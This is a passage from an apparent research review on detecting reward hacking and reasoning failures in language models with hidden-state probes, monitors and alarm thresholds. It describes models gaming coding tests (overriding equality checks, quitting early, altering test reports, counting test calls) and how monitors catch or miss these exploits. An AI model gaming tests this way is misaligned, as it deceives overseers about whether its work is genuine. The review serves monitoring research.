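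Their main monitor scores each token using hidden states from two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. In the earlier example of 20 suspicious tokens among 200, this average would be 0.95 instead of 0.185. The monitor's AUROC was 0.949 after 75% of the model's last turn and 0.987 at the end. On problems where the model could not edit the tests, the AUROC was 0.716 after 25% of the turn and 0.997 at the end.

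These figures show that hidden states can reveal shortcuts before the model stops writing. But much of the offending code may already exist at the 75% mark, so the monitor may not be detecting the shortcut before the model writes it, as Jiang and colleagues also point out. The prompt also openly encouraged cheating, although the trained monitors still separated shortcuts from honest work when the researchers removed that encouragement.

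The choice of label mattered even within one model. On problems with editable tests, Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors to recognise only shortcuts that succeeded. Under this labelling, an answer that deleted one test but still failed another counted as sound, even though the model had tried to cheat. When tested on all attempted shortcuts, the main monitor had an AUROC of 0.65, and another that reads the same hidden states had 0.30, which is worse than guessing. Training on attempted shortcuts raised these to 0.98 and 0.96.

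### Preparing a monitor before the model changes

All these monitors were trained on models that already cheated. Ustaomeroglu and Qu make the same point about several other studies, including *Monitoring and discovering reward hacking with internal representations during LLM evaluations* (Bergen and colleagues, 2026). A developer who waits for a model to cheat before training a monitor has none when hacking first appears. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore trained theirs on GPT-OSS-20B before reinforcement learning, when manual checks confirmed only five hacks in 1,995 answers.

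Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 1,035 examples, each with reasoning and a solution. Of these, 534 used an exploit, 247 considered one and rejected it, and 254 never mentioned one. The rejected exploits help train the monitor to distinguish using a hack from talking about it. The researchers ran this text through GPT-OSS and recorded the hidden states at layer 11, so GPT-OSS did not have to produce any hacks itself.

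The monitor compresses those hidden states using a method from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026). The idea comes from physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking each molecule. A small network f reads all the hidden states up to token t, each with 2,880 numbers, and produces a summary of 128 numbers:

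z_t = f(h_1, …, h_t)

A second network, T, tries to predict the next summary from the current one alone. Training reduces the prediction error

|T(z_t) − z_(t+1)|

where the absolute differences are added up over the 128 numbers. To make the next summary predictable, f has to keep information that persists from token to token, such as whether the model is checking an example or planning an exploit. It can discard details that matter only for the current word.

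The function f could trivially satisfy this objective by outputting the same summary every time. To discourage this, training computes the target z_(t+1) with a slowly updated copy of f, which usually keeps the summaries from becoming constant. In the original study, the summaries predicted their own next values better than raw hidden states or sparse-autoencoder features did. That alone is weak evidence that the summaries are good descriptions, because anything that changes slowly is easy to predict.

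Ustaomeroglu and Qu added a second training goal for the reward-hacking monitor. The first of the 128 numbers, passed through a logistic function, had to indicate whether each token belonged to a hack. They then froze the monitor and applied it to the model after 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Results on the later model

Hacks appeared in 278 of 553 answers from the later model. The monitor separated hacking from other text token by token with an AUROC of 0.995. That figure excludes some of the hardest cases, because the researchers did not score passages where the model considered a hack without committing to it.

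The detector flags a whole answer if at least 20 of its tokens score above 0.7. It flagged all 278 hacked answers and 14 of the 275 others, a false positive rate of 5.1%. If 1% of answers were hacks, the same rates would give about 10 correct flags and 50 false ones per 1,000 answers.

Some of the false alarms are arguably correct. In ten of them, a judge had marked hacking-related passages in the reasoning. In one, the model committed to using AlwaysEqual but the answer ended before it wrote any code, so the labelling rule did not count it as a hack. In others, the model proposed an exploit and then abandoned it, or used "hack" to mean a placeholder that always returned the same value.

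The test was not fully blind to the later model. The researchers had looked at its outputs before choosing the alarm rule, and those who designed the prompt for the synthetic examples had read some of its answers. The AUROC does not depend on the alarm rule, but knowing the later model's style could have made the synthetic examples more realistic than a developer could make them before seeing that model's answers.

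To find out why the monitor transferred so well, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained three more versions, using the later model's own answers, its hidden states or both. All four versions caught every hacked answer and raised similar numbers of false alarms. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed how often the model hacked much more than how its hidden states represent hacking. The reinforcement learning was a single, fairly small update with one random seed, so the monitor might work less well after longer training.

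### Before the first hacking token

The alarm can go off while the model is still writing its answer, because each score uses only the text so far. But it takes 20 high-scoring tokens to trigger the alarm, and the researchers counted alarms over complete answers without measuring how early they occurred.

They studied timing with another version of the summaries, trained only to predict their own next values and not to recognise hacks. They sorted these summaries into 64 clusters and merged the clusters into 12 groups. Two groups counted as hack-associated because more than half of their labelled tokens, in a separate set of answers, belonged to hacks. For each token, the researchers calculated

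similarity to the nearest hack-associated cluster − similarity to the nearest other cluster

They then lined up the 278 hacked answers at the first token labelled as hacking. On average, this difference began to rise before that token. It still did when they used only the 205 answers with at least 400 tokens before the label, so the rise was not caused by averaging over different answers at different positions.

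The rise may not give much early warning. The labels leave out the first and last 10% of each hacking passage, so in a 300-token passage the first labelled token comes 30 tokens after the hack begins. Ustaomeroglu and Qu acknowledge that the model may also have discussed the exploit earlier without committing to it. Anyone reading the text could have noticed that too. The study gives no alarm threshold, lead time or false-alarm rate for the rise.

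### Steering away from the hack

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the frozen monitor to change what the later model wrote. Whenever a token's score exceeded 0.5, they moved its hidden state in three steps, each in the direction that lowered the score fastest. The steps added up to the average length of a hidden state, which is a large change.

Steering reduced hacking from 24 of 64 answers (37.5%) to none. The model still solved the 12 problems it had solved honestly without steering, plus two more. On at least 22 of the 24 problems it had hacked, it therefore wrote code that failed the tests or gave no answer, and the total number of unanswered problems rose. Steering in the opposite direction increased hacking, which is good evidence that the monitor measures something that affects the model's behavior.

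A linear probe trained on the same examples also eliminated hacking at this steering strength, with the same number of honest solutions, so the predictive summaries were not essential for this result. The summaries did better only when the researchers steered more strongly. Both monitors also kept hacking near zero for 720 steps in all three seeds when the researchers penalized flagged tokens during reinforcement learning.

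### Exploits nobody listed

Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew which exploits to expect. The synthetic examples covered AlwaysEqual, quitting early and altering the test report, the same three that the later model used. A further check of the steered answers found a different exploit. At twice the usual steering strength, one program counted the tests' calls to it and returned a prepared string for each, in order. It passed without solving the problem, and the rule for detecting hacks did not cover it.

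Jiang and colleagues tested whether monitors can detect unfamiliar shortcuts by leaving some kinds out of training. The monitors' AUROC was 0.99 for unfamiliar shortcuts in the solution file, but only 0.76 to 0.82 for tampering with the tests. In a different coding environment, the main monitor's AUROC fell to 0.63, although another version reached 0.92. A monitor can therefore generalise to new exploits, but a high score on familiar ones does not show that it will.

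Methods that don't need hack labels might help researchers notice something they were not looking for. The summaries trained only to predict themselves placed 93% of the hacking tokens in the two hack-associated groups, and a researcher who read samples from those groups would see the model discussing how to fool the tests. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed labels to pick out the groups, and the training text already contained the exploits. Code that quit early went into a general group for final answers, where it would be easy to miss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test these groups as a monitor.

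*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a surprising behavior, though it was found over a training run and not within one answer. The agents earned a small reward for each message they sent, and a sparse-autoencoder feature showed that they had, predictably, started sending duplicates. While looking into this, the researchers found that the agents were also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second feature tracked this habit, and the researchers confirmed it with a simple text search once they knew what to search for.

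## Signals of reasoning drift inside a chain of thought

A chain of thought can end in a wrong answer because the model never found the right one, or because it found the right one and then lost it. Only the second is drift, and it is the rarer case. Of the 2,936 mathematics chains from Zhou and colleagues, 698 ended wrong, and only 100 of those (14%) had shown a correct answer at any check in the first 2,048 tokens. Even a perfect detector of wrong final answers would therefore mostly flag chains in which these checks found no correct answer.

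### The answer now and the answer at the end

Zhou and colleagues separate the two failures with three quantities, which they define at every point in a chain:

- the commitment is the chance of a correct answer if the model has to stop reasoning and answer now;
- the verdict is the chance of a correct final answer if the model carries on;
- the drift is the expected change in the commitment over the next step.

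When the chain ends, the current answer is the final answer, so the commitment and the verdict are equal. Any gap between them at an earlier point must therefore come from the drift that remains:

commitment − verdict = −(sum of the expected drift from now to the end)

Suppose the commitment is 0.8 and the verdict is 0.6. Out of 100 such chains, stopping now would give 80 correct answers and continuing would give 60, so continuing lowers expected accuracy by 0.2. That loss could come from a drift of −0.05 at each of four steps, or from a drop of 0.3 followed by a recovery of 0.1.

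If another chain has the same verdict, 0.6, but a commitment of 0.4, the expected gain from continuing is 0.2. A probe that predicts only whether the final answer will be correct would give both chains 0.6, so a developer couldn't use it to decide which one to stop.

Tracking that forecast over time doesn't help either. If a perfect forecast of success were expected to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, it should already be 0.5. It therefore changes only in response to something unexpected, whether further reasoning helps or hurts, so a steady forecast is not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

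### Estimating both by running the model

The model doesn't output either probability, so Zhou and colleagues estimated them from its behavior. They found the current answer by cutting the chain every 512 tokens, closing the thinking section and asking for a boxed answer. They estimated the verdict by letting the model continue several times from the same point and counting how often it finished with the right answer.

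They sampled four continuations from each of 379 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B chains, starting at the first check where the model had a correct answer. They chose these points without looking at how the chains ended. Of the continuations, 96.4% finished correct, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points compared with stopping. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, and all four lost it at only three.

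The losses were concentrated at the 12 points whose original chains had ended wrong. There, 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. Part of this apparent loss comes from initial answers that were correct by luck. When the researchers sampled the immediate answer 16 times at each of the 12 points, it was right 80% of the time on average.

Another experiment shows why the current answer alone is a poor guide to the final one. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning that claimed the model had made an error and named a wrong answer as correct. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, close to the 94.4% it reached without the inserted sentence. A monitor that tracked only the current answer would have stopped the model before it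 could recover.

### Hard problems and lost answers

Accuracy can fall in long chains even when no answer gets worse, because chains with correct answers may finish sooner. If three of four running chains have correct answers and two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75% to 50%.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept reasoning improved accuracy by 8.5 points, but the exit of chains that finished early, most of them correct, lowered it by 16.8 points. Zhou and colleagues found the same opposing effects in five other models, so a long chain is much more a sign of a hard problem than of the model losing a correct answer.

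A model's hidden state can indicate a problem's difficulty before the reasoning starts. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites a linear probe that separated competition problems a model would fail from those it would solve, using only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Such a probe may be useful, but it can't be tracking drift, because the model hasn't written anything yet.

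A signal that predicts lost answers could reflect the problem rather than the reasoning, because losses cluster in particular problems. Zhou and colleagues ran eight new chains on each of 367 problems. On problems where an earlier chain had lost a correct answer, 23.8% of the new chains also lost one, compared with 2.1% on problems where the earlier chain had kept it. Ten problems accounted for 40% of all losses.

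### An alarm for falling commitment

Zhou and colleagues also tried to estimate the commitment and the verdict from the hidden states of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one. They trained one linear probe to predict whether the current forced answer was correct, and another to predict whether the final answer would be. The final-answer probe reached an AUROC of 0.747 on the smaller model and 0.735 on the larger.

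They then trained a small network to predict the next change in the commitment probe's output. Their alarm adds up these predicted changes and goes off when the total falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the alarm would go off on 10% of the chains that kept a correct answer.

On the test problems, the alarm went off in 13% of the chains that kept a correct answer and in neither of the two that lost one. For the larger model, it went off in 14% of the chains that kept a correct answer and in one of the two that lost one. Two failures per model are too few to measure a detection rate, but the network's average predictions were also in the wrong direction. It predicted that the commitment would rise in chains that lost the answer, and faster than in chains that kept it.

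The verdict and commitment probes don't seem to measure their quantities cleanly. Changes in an exact verdict would be unpredictable, but changes in the verdict probe's output were about as predictable as changes in the commitment probe's output. The researchers could not tell whether the hidden states they used lacked the necessary information or the probes estimated it badly.

Stopping chains when the alarm went off reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 77.3% to 74.5%. Even stopping each chain at the best check, chosen using the correct answers, would have raised accuracy only to 79.1%. So in this setting, a much better drift alarm could save many tokens but would lead to few additional correct answers.

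### The point of lost recovery

Subhnil and colleagues asked when a wrong answer becomes unavoidable in practice. They call the text up to a given step a prefix, and they call a prefix recoverable if the model can still reach the correct answer from it. They had the model continue from the prefix, usually eight times, and recorded how often it answered correctly.

One failed set of continuations doesn't settle the matter, because the original chain may later reach a better position. The researchers therefore take the highest success rate at the current step or any later one. Recovery is lost at the first step where this rate is 0.1 or less. For example, suppose the continuations from one chain gave these results:

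| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate from this step | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rate from here on | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The chain becomes permanently unrecoverable at step 8. Step 4 doesn't count as that point, even though every continuation from it failed, because the chain was recoverable again at step 6.

This definition sorts wrong answers into capability gaps, which were unrecoverable from the start, lost recoveries, which became unrecoverable partway through, and near misses, which were still recoverable at the last step. The researchers applied it to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using hard mathematics problems. The table also shows how often a probe trained on final answers missed each kind of failure, meaning that at the end of the reasoning it gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right:

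| Failure | Share of wrong answers, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost recovery | 39% | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

When a chain of thought can no longer recover, the model may never have held the correct answer, only a reasonable chance of reaching it. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the verdict has fallen to nearly zero, whatever the commitment was before.

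### What the training label teaches a probe

Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on three kinds of label:

- whether the final answer was correct, with the same label for every step in the chain;
- the success rate of fresh continuations from each prefix;
- the step at which recovery was lost.

The first kind needs only a check of the final answer. The probe trained on it, called the confidence probe, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 at both model sizes. But as the table shows, it was much better at catching near misses than lost recoveries, perhaps because a model that has settled on a wrong answer looks much like one that has settled on a right one.

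The probe still missed lost recoveries more often than near misses after the researchers accounted for problem difficulty, chain length, the position of the answer and the highest success rate at any tested point in the chain. The gap was 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller.

In the larger model, the confidence probe scored a random lost recovery above a random near miss 76% of the time. A probe trained partly on continuation success rates did so only 40% of the time, although both read hidden states from the same two layers. The new training label favours this reversal because a near miss, by definition, has a success rate above 0.1 at the last step. The probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the label may not explain the whole reversal. A probe reading the same hidden states can therefore rate a lost recovery as either safer or riskier than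 a near miss, depending on how researchers train it.

Another classifier separated capability gaps from lost recoveries, which the confidence probe could not do. It used the activations of transcoders, networks that approximate part of each layer with a few active features. For the larger model, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used no internal information. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.62. The classifier is applied to a complete chain that has already failed, so it could help a developer decide whether another attempt is worthwhile, but it gives no warning during the first attempt.

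### Finding the step

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe directly on the third kind of label to find the point of lost recovery. The probe reads the hidden states of a finished chain and picks the step most likely to be that point. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within two steps of the labelled one, which is a generous margin because each step has at least 400 tokens.

One baseline for the probe is a rule that always places the loss of recovery at a fixed fraction of the chain. This rule does well because the loss tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

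| Test | Probe within two steps | Length rule within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, probe trained to pick the step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, same design, stricter separation of problems | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B, probe trained on continuation success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

In the first test, the probe did worse than the length rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five of the probes beat the rule by 2.6 points, but only under one of two ways of weighting the training data. This result suggests that the hidden states hold a little information beyond length. Both the probe and the rule need the whole chain, so neither could warn a developer in real time.

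The confidence probe's score, which is available while the model writes, hardly changed at the crucial step. In the larger model, it was 3.5 percentage points lower there than at other steps of the same chain, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. In the smaller model, there was no difference from steps in a similar position.

Noisy labels probably explain part of the failure. If the true success rate from a prefix is 20%, eight independent continuations will all fail about 17% of the time, so a recoverable prefix can be labeled unrecoverable. The researchers also found that they had read many hidden states from the wrong position. For about half the chains, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. A probe trained on more accurate data might perform better.

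The definition depends on what happens later in the chain, and two chains with the same prefix can lose the ability to recover at different steps. Even with better data, a probe that uses only the prefix could therefore estimate the risk but couldn't always identify the exact step.

Running more continuations works better. A search that tested an average of 6.6 prefixes per chain came within two steps of the labelled point in 80.4% of cases. This figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same success rates that had produced the labels. Each prefix also requires at least four continuations of up to 4,096 tokens.

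### Where errors begin and whether the model can undo them

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first mistake instead of the last chance to recover. They tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Zhou and colleagues on competition mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro judged each segment of the reasoning, and people checked the quality of its labels. Over 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the chain, and 43.5% of the wrong chains contained just one invalid segment.

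This early start is compatible with the late loss of recovery that Subhnil and colleagues found. A model might make a mistake early and still have a fair chance of noticing it for much of the chain. But neither study located both points in the same chains, and relative positions can mislead because they depend on the chain's length. A mistake at token 1,000 is a third of the way through a 3,000-token chain but a tenth of the way through a 10,000-token one. The wrong chains in Zhu and colleagues' study were much longer than the right ones, mostly because the model kept building on the mistake.

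To see whether the model could avoid the mistake, the researchers sampled new continuations from the last valid segment. In more than 20% of the wrong chains, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. That share depends on the number of attempts. If each continuation has a 5% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 64 will succeed 96% of the time. A chain can therefore count as "recoverable" even if the model would usually get the answer wrong.

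Entropy rose sharply, on average, at the segment where the mistake occurred. Zhu and colleagues built a method called GUARD on this finding. When entropy at the start of a new segment is high compared with the chain so far, GUARD generates three short continuations, one beginning with "Wait," and another with "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. They report better answers on several benchmarks. That alone doesn't show that the spikes mark mistakes, since trying alternatives at randomly chosen segments might also help.

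An average spike can be a poor guide to individual steps, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, found with a related measure. They studied Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks. Their system uses a language model to translate each step into a formal operation, and a program then checks it against everything the reasoning has established so far. Four expert annotators reviewed the steps that this system and several simpler methods had flagged as unsupported:

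| Method | Flagged steps that the experts confirmed | Confirmed steps that the method flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Lowest token confidence | 11% | 11% |
| A model trained to score reasoning steps | 9% | 9% |

Low confidence mostly flagged ordinary reasoning. ARBOR does much better, but it works from the text, so it isn't an internal signal. It also needs formal rules for each task, so it wouldn't transfer easily to open-ended questions.

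Its results do help separate harmful steps from merely wasteful ones. Among chains of similar length on the same task, those with a step that the established results didn't permit had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer. Chains that abandoned a promising line of reasoning had nearly the same odds as the others (1.07 times), because the model usually reached the answer some other way. Chains that kept searching after finding a complete correct solution had only 0.08 times the odds. This doesn't show that the extra searching helped, because chains that have found a solution are already likely to end correctly. But it does suggest that few of the wrong answers came from abandoning a correct one, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results on mathematics.

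### Reasoning energy

The signals so far come from the output or from probes trained on hidden states. In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much a reasoning step changes as it passes through the network's layers. They call this reasoning energy, which is unrelated to the energy loss that Miao and colleagues measured in RLHF.

For each step of the reasoning, the calculation goes as follows:

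1. At every layer, record how similar the hidden states of each pair of tokens in the step are. This gives a matrix G, which the researchers centre by removing its row and column averages.
2. Compare the matrices from neighbouring layers using centred kernel alignment, CKA = tr(G G′) / (|G| |G′|). Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and |G| is the overall size of the matrix. A value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities hasn't changed.
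3. Add up 1 − CKA over all pairs of neighbouring layers.

If a network had four layers and the three CKA values were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, the energy would be 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.45. Wei and colleagues interpret high energy as computational effort. That is plausible, but they measure a change in geometry, and its scale varies greatly between models. The energy of a step ranged from about 10 to 27.5 in Gemma-3-4B and from about 2 to 7 in Llama-3.2-3B.

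Wrong chains tended to have lower energy at certain kinds of step, particularly near the end. To test whether this could predict errors, the researchers summarised each finished chain with seven numbers describing its energy and five describing the sequence of step types. They added the token count and trained a logistic regression. These are some of its F1 scores for finding wrong answers:

| Model and benchmark | Energy, step types and token count | Token count alone |
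|---|---|---|
| Gemma, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.293 | 0.200 |
| Gemma, harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.746 | 0.691 |
| Phi-4-mini, harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Phi-4-mini, everyday knowledge (CSQA) | 0.462 | 0.464 |
| Gemma, true-or-false questions (StrategyQA) | 0.459 | 0.460 |
| Llama, true-or-false questions (StrategyQA) | 0.491 | 0.580 |

Token count alone matched or slightly beat the full method on several of the short tasks, and clearly beat it for Llama on StrategyQA. The full method includes token count, so its other features must have hurt there. The StrategyQA training set had only about 480 chains, so the regression may have fitted noise. The test set had about 137 chains, so small differences in either direction are weak evidence.

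Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. For Llama on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the energy method, token count and all four measures based on output probabilities scored exactly 0.900. A detector that flagged every answer would get the same score if about 82% of the answers were wrong. The energy features helped Gemma most on mathematics, so they may carry some information beyond length. But each feature summarises a whole chain, and the chains being compared come from different problems, so the features could be measuring the difficulty of the problem rather than drift.

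### Predicting an unsafe answer before the reasoning ends

The clearest early prediction concerns safety rather than correctness. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tests whether a model's chain of thought can be used to predict an unsafe final response. People, capable language models and text classifiers made predictions from the text of the reasoning, while a linear probe used the model's activations as it wrote that text.

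The probe predicted unsafe responses significantly better than any text-based method. The reasoning often didn't reflect what the model went on to do, which misled both the people and the classifiers who read it. The probe also performed well on early segments of the reasoning, before the model had finished, and the result held across model sizes, model families and safety benchmarks.

This probe estimates what Zhou and colleagues call a verdict, but for safety instead of correctness. A verdict is more useful here than in mathematics, where a developer deciding whether to stop a chain needs to know whether the current answer is better than the one to come. A developer who expects an unsafe response can interrupt the model or withhold the response, regardless of what the model would have answered earlier.

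However, an accurate early forecast doesn't show that the model drifted. A model may be heading for an unsafe response from its first token, and a probe could do well early on partly by detecting a harmful request. A probe on the prompt alone would show how much of the prediction comes from the request. To detect drift, a probe would also have to identify the chains in which the model was initially heading for a safe response but later shifted towards an unsafe one.

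## Whether internal signals add anything to simpler checks

In a small 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, a probe identified reward hacks almost perfectly, but it added nothing because a line of code that reads the answer could identify them just as well.

### A planted bug that a string match could catch

The model had to solve arithmetic problems such as 25 − 12 − 18, and a program checked its final answer. The experimenter planted a bug that made the program also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For this problem, it would accept 55 as well as −5.

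At first, GRPO training had no effect on hacking, because the model never produced the all-plus number. The experimenter made three changes to bring the exploit within reach:

- the prompt gave the all-plus number as the answer from a previous attempt;
- a worked example showed that number being copied;
- the sums grew to eight terms, so honest arithmetic often failed.

The hack rate then rose from 0 to 1 in about five training steps, and true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.

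The experimenter trained linear probes to separate hacked answers from honest ones and compared the best of them with simpler measures:

| What the detector reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over the generated tokens | 0.998 |
| Hidden states at the first few generated tokens | 0.996 |
| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| The model's own output probability | 0.91 |
| Hidden state at the last token of the prompt | 0.565 |

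Checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time. Hacked answers were only a few tokens long, so the tokens used in the second row already contained the copied number, even though the result looks like an early warning. Before the model wrote anything, the probe performed close to chance.

The probe added nothing here. The experiment is weaker evidence about early warning in general, because the hack spread to nearly every answer within five steps, leaving hardly any time for a warning. That also makes it unclear how many honest answers the probe had to learn from. The string match requires knowing in advance which number the model copies, although the probe's labels required the same knowledge.

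A probe might be more useful for a hack that looks like a real solution. To encourage such a hack, the experimenter required at least four lines of working, which the grader did not check. The model could earn the reward by writing fake steps and ending with the number from the prompt, but it never learned to. The hack rate reached 0.06 once and otherwise stayed at zero, while true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The experimenter again attributes this to the reachability condition, since the model apparently never sampled a fake derivation that training could reward.

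The experimenter cautions that this result comes from one small model, one toy task and single seeds. Probes may be more useful where no program can verify the answer, as with reward models trained on human preferences.

Even verifiable tasks don't always offer a simple check for reward hacking. When Wang and colleagues leaked correct answers into mathematics prompts, the hacked answers were correct, so checking the final answer would have caught none of them. Some also came with plausible derivations, which shows that disguised hacks can emerge.

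Internal states may also add more when predicting which choice a model will make. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a hidden-state probe with simple features of the prompt. In predicting whether an answer would be correct, the probe beat the best simple features by at most about 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. In predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, it beat them by 7.4 points.

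### What a warning signal has to pass

A claimed warning signal should therefore:

- beat the cheap alternatives, which are checking the output, counting tokens and, during training, looking at the current failure rate;
- separate failed from sound attempts at the same problem;
- still track the failure once the trend they share over training is removed;
- use a threshold fixed before the test;
- work across several random seeds;
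- stay quiet in runs that never fail.

Few of the signals described so far have been tested in all of these ways. For example, Beigi and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar hack rates but did not match them by training step.

Simple measures can be hard for internal signals to improve on. Verma reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. These signs include falling entropy, a shrinking spread of rewards and, for agents that use tools, more outputs that the software can't parse. Verma advises developers to set all alarm thresholds before the run starts. An internal signal that gave 40 steps of warning would add little to these measures. But these figures concern runs whose reward eventually breaks. In reward hacking the reward keeps rising, so the same measures may look normal.

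### Answer length

Token count alone matched reasoning energy on several tasks. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in repetition loops, where every looping answer ran to the 4,096-token limit. A rule that flags the last token of any answer that reaches the limit therefore had an AUROC of about 0.999, but it could not give early warning because by then the loop had used up all the tokens.

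To measure warning instead, they set each detector's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation answers would raise an alarm. They then ran it on new answers and checked whether the first alarm came before the first token of the loop:

| Alarms that came before the loop | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Best rule based on text or confidence | 30% | 36% | 20% |
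| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |

The probe's median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop started in Apertus and 137 tokens before in Llama, but 108 tokens after it started in Mistral. The results varied little across three seeds. This is some of the best evidence that hidden states can provide warning when simpler rules don't, at least in two of the three models.

However, the comparison does not include an alarm that simply goes off at a fixed token number. Such an alarm might also precede many loops, because loops in Apertus and Llama typically began after the point where a healthy answer would have ended. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may rely partly on position. The Llama probe also did much worse on prompts from unfamiliar sources, where only 20% of its first alarms came before the loop.

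### Problem difficulty

A detector can also score well by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, failing once on the first and nine times on the second. A detector that gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90. But it can't show which attempts at a task to stop, because it gives all ten the same score.

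The same thing happened across 80,036 runs by coding agents, where a score based only on how often the same model had failed its other attempts at the same task reached 0.945.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models after one to ten turns. Among attempts at the same task, the probes' average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, three simple length measures beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 when tasks were pooled, although length was no better than guessing within a task. Signals from the agents' visible behavior grew stronger later in some runs and were clearer for weaker agents. In a simulation based on recorded runs, stopping attempts early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

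*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found similar results for mathematical reasoning. A reconstruction of an earlier probe, which reads hidden states after four tokens, had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within individual problems.

Bulut also ran a test whose rules were fixed in advance. A baseline given only the question and the identity of the answering model predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measures from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and hidden-state geometry, raised this to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so there was no clear gain, though a moderate one remains possible.

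These results concern failure in general and may not apply to reward hacking, where Jiang and colleagues' monitor did well even within individual programming problems.

### Shared trends and healthy runs

Training itself makes unrelated quantities correlate. Suppose a developer records a signal and the hack rate at six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
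| Signal | 10 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 21 |
| Hack rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 10% |

The signal and the hack rate both rise at every checkpoint, so their rank correlation is 1. The hack rate has the same correlation with the checkpoint number. But the signal rises most between checkpoints where the hack rate rises least, and the correlation between their changes is −1. Researchers can remove the shared trend by comparing these changes, or by comparing different runs at the same training step.

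The classical signs of a tipping point, such as rising variance, are also prone to false positives when outside conditions change over time, according to *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026). During training, the model, its answers and often the learning rate all change.

Researchers who study only failed runs are likely to miss false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance and found that common warning statistics still gave an elevated rate of false positives. The fallacy is to assume that if most collapses follow a warning, most warnings are followed by a collapse. For example, even if entropy falls before all ten failures in a study, the fall doesn't help predict failure if it also occurs in every healthy run.

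*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a developer needs at least 59 independent healthy cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. If 5% of healthy cases score above some level, the chance that none of m independent cases does is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59.

Collecting 59 healthy cases is easy when each case is an answer, but it takes a lot of compute when each case is a training run. At about 28 GPU hours per run, the average in *SimHack*, 59 healthy runs would take about 1,650 GPU hours. Wang's test of hidden-state measures had three healthy runs, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* had eleven.

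Repeating failed runs is also important, because when failure begins varies by chance, as it did in *SimHack*. A 40-step lead in one run could easily shrink or disappear in the next.

### From a good score to a useful alarm

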